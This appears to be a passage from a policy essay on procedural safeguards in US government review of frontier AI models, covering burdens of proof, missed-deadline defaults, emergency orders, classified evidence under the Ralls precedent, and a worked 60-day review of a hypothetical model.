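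Outsiders could also have the right to request a review. The EU's scientific panel can already alert the AI Office, and under ARI's plan a whistleblower's disclosure or an incident report could lead to an extra examination. But companies may use this right against each other. Anyone can petition the FDA, for example, and drug makers have used petitions to delay cheaper competitors. Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows how much damage one complaint can do if officials act on it too quickly. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence it can reproduce and, if it refuses a request, give its reasons by a fixed date.

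### Between the referral and the ruling

The most direct protection against prejudgment is to have different people make the two decisions, as the CMA does. For first approvals, Congress would have to write this separation into the AI statute. ARI would also rotate examiners periodically to address a different danger, that they will grow too close to a developer, as FDA officials did with the maker of Aduhelm.

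Finding enough people without a conflict of interest is difficult. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, recommends that researchers and engineers work temporarily at CAISI. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on that blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, replies that a credible evaluator has to hire people from frontier developers because hardly anyone else has the expertise. Rules on recusal and on waiting periods between jobs are therefore necessary, but the blueprint contains none. Each such rule also reduces the number of people who can work on a given case.

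Whoever makes the ruling should not discuss the case privately with the developer or with the official who referred it, because the other side can't answer claims it never hears. American law already restricts such talks in formal hearings. For AI, a complete ban on such talks would lose too much of what testers know but haven't written down. A rule could instead let testers talk to the decision-makers only if the developer is present or can read a note of the conversation in the file. This would keep most of that knowledge. None of the main American proposals seems to include such a rule.

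Outside technical advisers can catch mistakes that everyone inside the agency shares. They add expense and delay, and those without security clearances can't see classified results. They also achieve little if officials can ignore them, as the FDA did with Aduhelm. The regulator should at least publish their advice and explain any departure from it.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Trahan's office, has a weak version of this safeguard. The Commerce Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security before restricting a model but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making a formal finding, but only if the department has published relevant methods. A Secretary who published no methods could therefore skip the assessment. Congress could easily close this gap by requiring an assessment every time.

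### At the ruling

Without a stated burden of proof, an official who referred a model can treat any remaining doubt as confirmation that the referral was right. *Certified Safe* puts the burden on the developer, while Rasser puts it on the government. ARI's approach in effect does both. It would halt a model's development or deployment while the developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, but the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to issue an emergency order.

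It is fair to ask a developer to show that it meets a list of requirements it has seen in advance. If officials object to something that is not on the list, they should have to prove their objection, since the developer had no chance to prepare. The drawback of putting the burden of proof on developers is that some safe models will stay off the market because nobody yet has a good test for a listed danger.

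Officials also need remedies short of a ban. If they can only approve or forbid a model, they may forbid one that needs only a small repair, or approve it unrepaired because a ban seems excessive. An order under the FRONTIER Act could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. It would have to describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. It would also cover modified versions of the model unless it exempted them. This would stop a developer from evading an order with a trivial change, but a repaired version would also stay restricted until the Secretary agreed to lift the restriction.

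A compromise also lets officials avoid a hard decision and gives them power over who gets a model first. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Trump's order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access by August, and researchers and small firms have little standing to negotiate for it. Compromises also work poorly for open models, because nobody can restrict what users do with downloaded weights.

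### If the deadline passes

A deadline protects developers from a review that never ends, but it can be hard to set well. Early drafts of Trump's order reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model. Mondaq describes the final 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation, so the figure may be a poor guide to how long a good review takes.

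The default rule for missed deadlines is more controversial. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, but if it ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. De Mooy also favours release by default, unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its basis. Khan objects that such a rule is weakest when the agency is most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead. By contrast, the 2025 bill that Biometric Update describes would prohibit developers from deploying a covered model, including as an open release, unless they were complying with the evaluation programme.

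Which default does less harm depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the unfinished model is dangerous, *h* the harm a dangerous model would do because it came out before the ruling, and *d* the cost of holding back a safe model until the reviewers finish. Assume that they then rule correctly. Release by default does less expected harm if

*p* × *h* < (1 − *p*) × *d*.

In the invented example, 9 of the 27 referred models are dangerous, so *p* is one third and release is better only if *h* is less than twice *d*.

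Suppose the reviewers need one more month, and a dangerous model would cause harm worth 1.5 times *d* in that month. If the model is closed, the developer can withdraw it after the ruling, so *h* is 1.5 times *d* and release is slightly better. If the developer publishes the weights and their use causes harm at the same rate for two years, *h* is 36 times *d* and prohibition is far better. Even for a closed model, one successful attack on a power grid in that month could make prohibition the better choice.

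The harm *h* includes only what the release adds, so it is small if anyone can already download an equally capable foreign model. Prohibiting release by default therefore makes most sense for an open model that is clearly more capable than those already available.

A body with both roles could abuse either default rule for a missed deadline. It could let a favoured model through by missing the deadline if the default is release, or hold back an unpopular one by never finishing the review if the default is to wait, all without writing a ruling. Different defaults for closed and open models would help. For a closed model, the body could extend the deadline once, briefly, with a public explanation, after which the developer could release the model to a limited group of users. An open model would stay unpublished until the ruling, but the developer could ask a court to order a decision. American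 courts can already order agencies to act when they delay unreasonably.

### After the ruling

An appeal to someone who took no part in the ruling corrects mistakes that the officials who made it don't want to admit. The 2024 bill sent appeals to the head of the same department, while De Mooy wants another government authority to hear them. De Mooy's option is better, though in the United States both authorities would probably answer to the president. Appeals also take experts' time, which could be a problem if developers appealed every condition.

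Of these safeguards, only court review puts the decision before someone the president can't dismiss. An article on Just Security predicted that courts would immediately stop the government from running a permit system without statutory support. But Lutnick lifted the restriction on Fable 5 after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it. Court review is therefore a better check on lasting restrictions than on short ones.

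Emergency orders should lapse unless renewed, because otherwise an official who acted on a first suspicion can leave the order in place and never test that suspicion. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger was too urgent. But the Act sets no limit on renewals of a final order, so the same Secretary could keep a model off the market for years, subject to court review.

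ARI's version is stricter. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court considered that request, but would lapse if the court took too long. If this had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court by the evening of Monday 15 June to keep its restriction on Fable 5. The drawback is that a dangerous model could go back on sale because a judge was slow to rule.

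Whenever a model is restricted, someone has to keep the evidence. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill published by Rep. Lieu's office, would require a company to preserve the model's weights and usage data after an emergency order, and government inspectors would check that the company had complied. Investigators could then establish whether the order had been justified.

Reports to the legislature take little effort, but they need to include the number of models officials cleared without a review, which is the figure most likely to reveal an overworked or lenient screener. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive every emergency order and a report twice a year. De Mooy wants public yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, the length of each review and the outcomes. Neither proposal would give Congress the number cleared without a review. Under De Mooy's proposal, officials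 who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end their powers unless Congress renewed them. ARI's whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress acted.

The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might also be able to override a restriction. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has had to do this by passing a law, which the president can veto. An override would therefore be most useful when the president no longer wanted to defend the restriction.

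Protection from dismissal would let officials rule against the president's wishes, but the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision has largely removed it for the heads of American agencies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Collin Burns, who headed CAISI for four days, had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job. CAISI had no permanent legal standing. Congress could grant it that standing, and could also require the president to explain a dismissal in advance, as it already does for inspectors general. But Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without the required notice.

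### Secret evidence and the Ralls case

A developer can't answer evidence that it isn't allowed to see. *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014) recounts the leading American case on this problem. In March 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four companies in Oregon to build wind farms near a military site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of officials from several departments, reviews foreign purchases for security risks. It investigated the deal after Ralls had completed it and imposed temporary restrictions. President Barack Obama then ordered Ralls to sell.

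Ralls had met the officials, submitted evidence and answered their questions, but nobody had told it what evidence they had against it. In July 2014 the D.C. Circuit (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, held that this violated due process. The government should have told Ralls what it intended to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the president decided. A company can't address officials' concerns if it has to guess what they are. The judges required this opportunity to reply even though they did not know whether it would have changed Obama's mind.

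The government could still withhold its classified evidence, and the court would not review whether the purchase threatened national security. Ralls had a right to a fair procedure because it already owned the companies. Wakeman notes that CFIUS could change its rules to require a review before a deal closes, which would weaken a later company's claim to that right.

The decision would probably help an AI developer most when the government withdraws a model already on sale, because the developer then has contracts and customers to lose. A developer waiting for its first approval would have a weaker claim. If Amazon's report on Fable 5 was not classified, Anthropic could have argued that it had a right to read it and reply before the Commerce Department acted. The department would have answered that in an emergency it may act first and hear objections later, an argument American courts sometimes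 accept.

A classified benchmark would weaken the developer's position further. If the NSA classified the tasks, the scores and the pass mark, *Ralls* might entitle the developer to little more than notice that its model had failed. An official who wanted to avoid an argument would also have a reason to classify more.

Congress could give developers more than the court did. It could require an unclassified summary stating which kind of skill caused concern, how far the model exceeded the threshold and which safeguards had failed. American criminal courts already allow such summaries in place of some secret documents. The developer's lawyers or engineers could see the rest if they had security clearances. The largest developers, some of which work for the Pentagon, probably employ people with clearances, but a small one may not. The regulator could also run an unclassified test alongside the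 secret one and rely on the unclassified results wherever possible. These measures would take work, and a careless summary could reveal to an attacker where a model's safeguards are weak.

Developers would need this evidence well before the ruling. According to Wakeman, companies withdrew during 38 of CFIUS's 168 investigations between 2008 and 2012, while only one deal reached the president. Companies that withdraw never reach the decision where *Ralls* would protect them.

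Courts normally drop a case once the disputed order has ended. But the D.C. Circuit's judges explained in their opinion that an order lasting less than two years is usually too short for the courts to review fully, so they may still rule if the company can reasonably expect the same treatment again. A developer could therefore continue its case after a 45-day emergency order had lapsed, provided it had not delayed. The opinion cites a pilot who lost this right after waiting 79 days to challenge an emergency decision about his licence.

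### One model in 60 days

Suppose a developer submits a model called Heron and plans to sell access first and publish the weights later. The regulator holds both roles and has enough experts to put different people on each step. The right-hand column shows what would change if the regulator employed only four people who could judge the tests.

| Day | What happens | With only four experts |
|---|---|---|
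| 1 | The developer sends its file. The regulator has two days to say if anything is missing | No change |
| 5 | A screener refers Heron because it exceeds the published hacking threshold, and gives written reasons | No change |
| 6–10 | The developer objects that the test used tools its customers won't have. An expert outside the screening team rejects the objection | A close colleague of the screener decides |
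| 6–35 | Four experts who took no part in the referral run a different set of tests | The screener joins the review, and the team reuses the first tests |
| 36 | The developer and a three-member panel get the report, with an unclassified summary of secret results | No change |
| 37–45 | The developer replies, and two outside advisers comment in writing | The advisers are the only experts who are new to the case |
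| 46–52 | The panel hears both sides and rules | The panel depends on the testers to explain the results |
| 53–60 | An official in another department decides any appeal | The official has the same difficulty as the panel |

The tests show that Heron can write working attacks on the software that controls factories. On day 52 the panel allows the developer to sell access to Heron, but only verified security firms may use that skill. The panel also forbids the developer from publishing the weights until it shows that users can't easily remove the safeguards. The developer appeals against the ban on publishing the weights and loses on day 60, after which it can go to court.

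With four experts, the regulator could still publish its threshold, give reasons, state the burden of proof, limit its remedies and report to Congress, because these safeguards depend more on lawyers and administrators than on testers. It could not provide separate people or separate tests. It could not keep the random sample either, since each extra review would occupy the whole team. The panel's members would still be new to the case, but they would rely largely on the screener's view of it. If one of the four had recently worked for Heron's developer, a recusal rule would leave only three.

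Reviews would then start to miss their deadlines. If a second developer submitted a model on day 20, the team could not begin testing it until day 36, 11 days late. The panel would rule on the 63rd day of that review instead of the 52nd. That is past the 60-day limit, so under release by default the model would be on sale before the ruling. Borrowing experts from other agencies, as the 2024 bill planned, could prevent this if those agencies could spare them at short notice.
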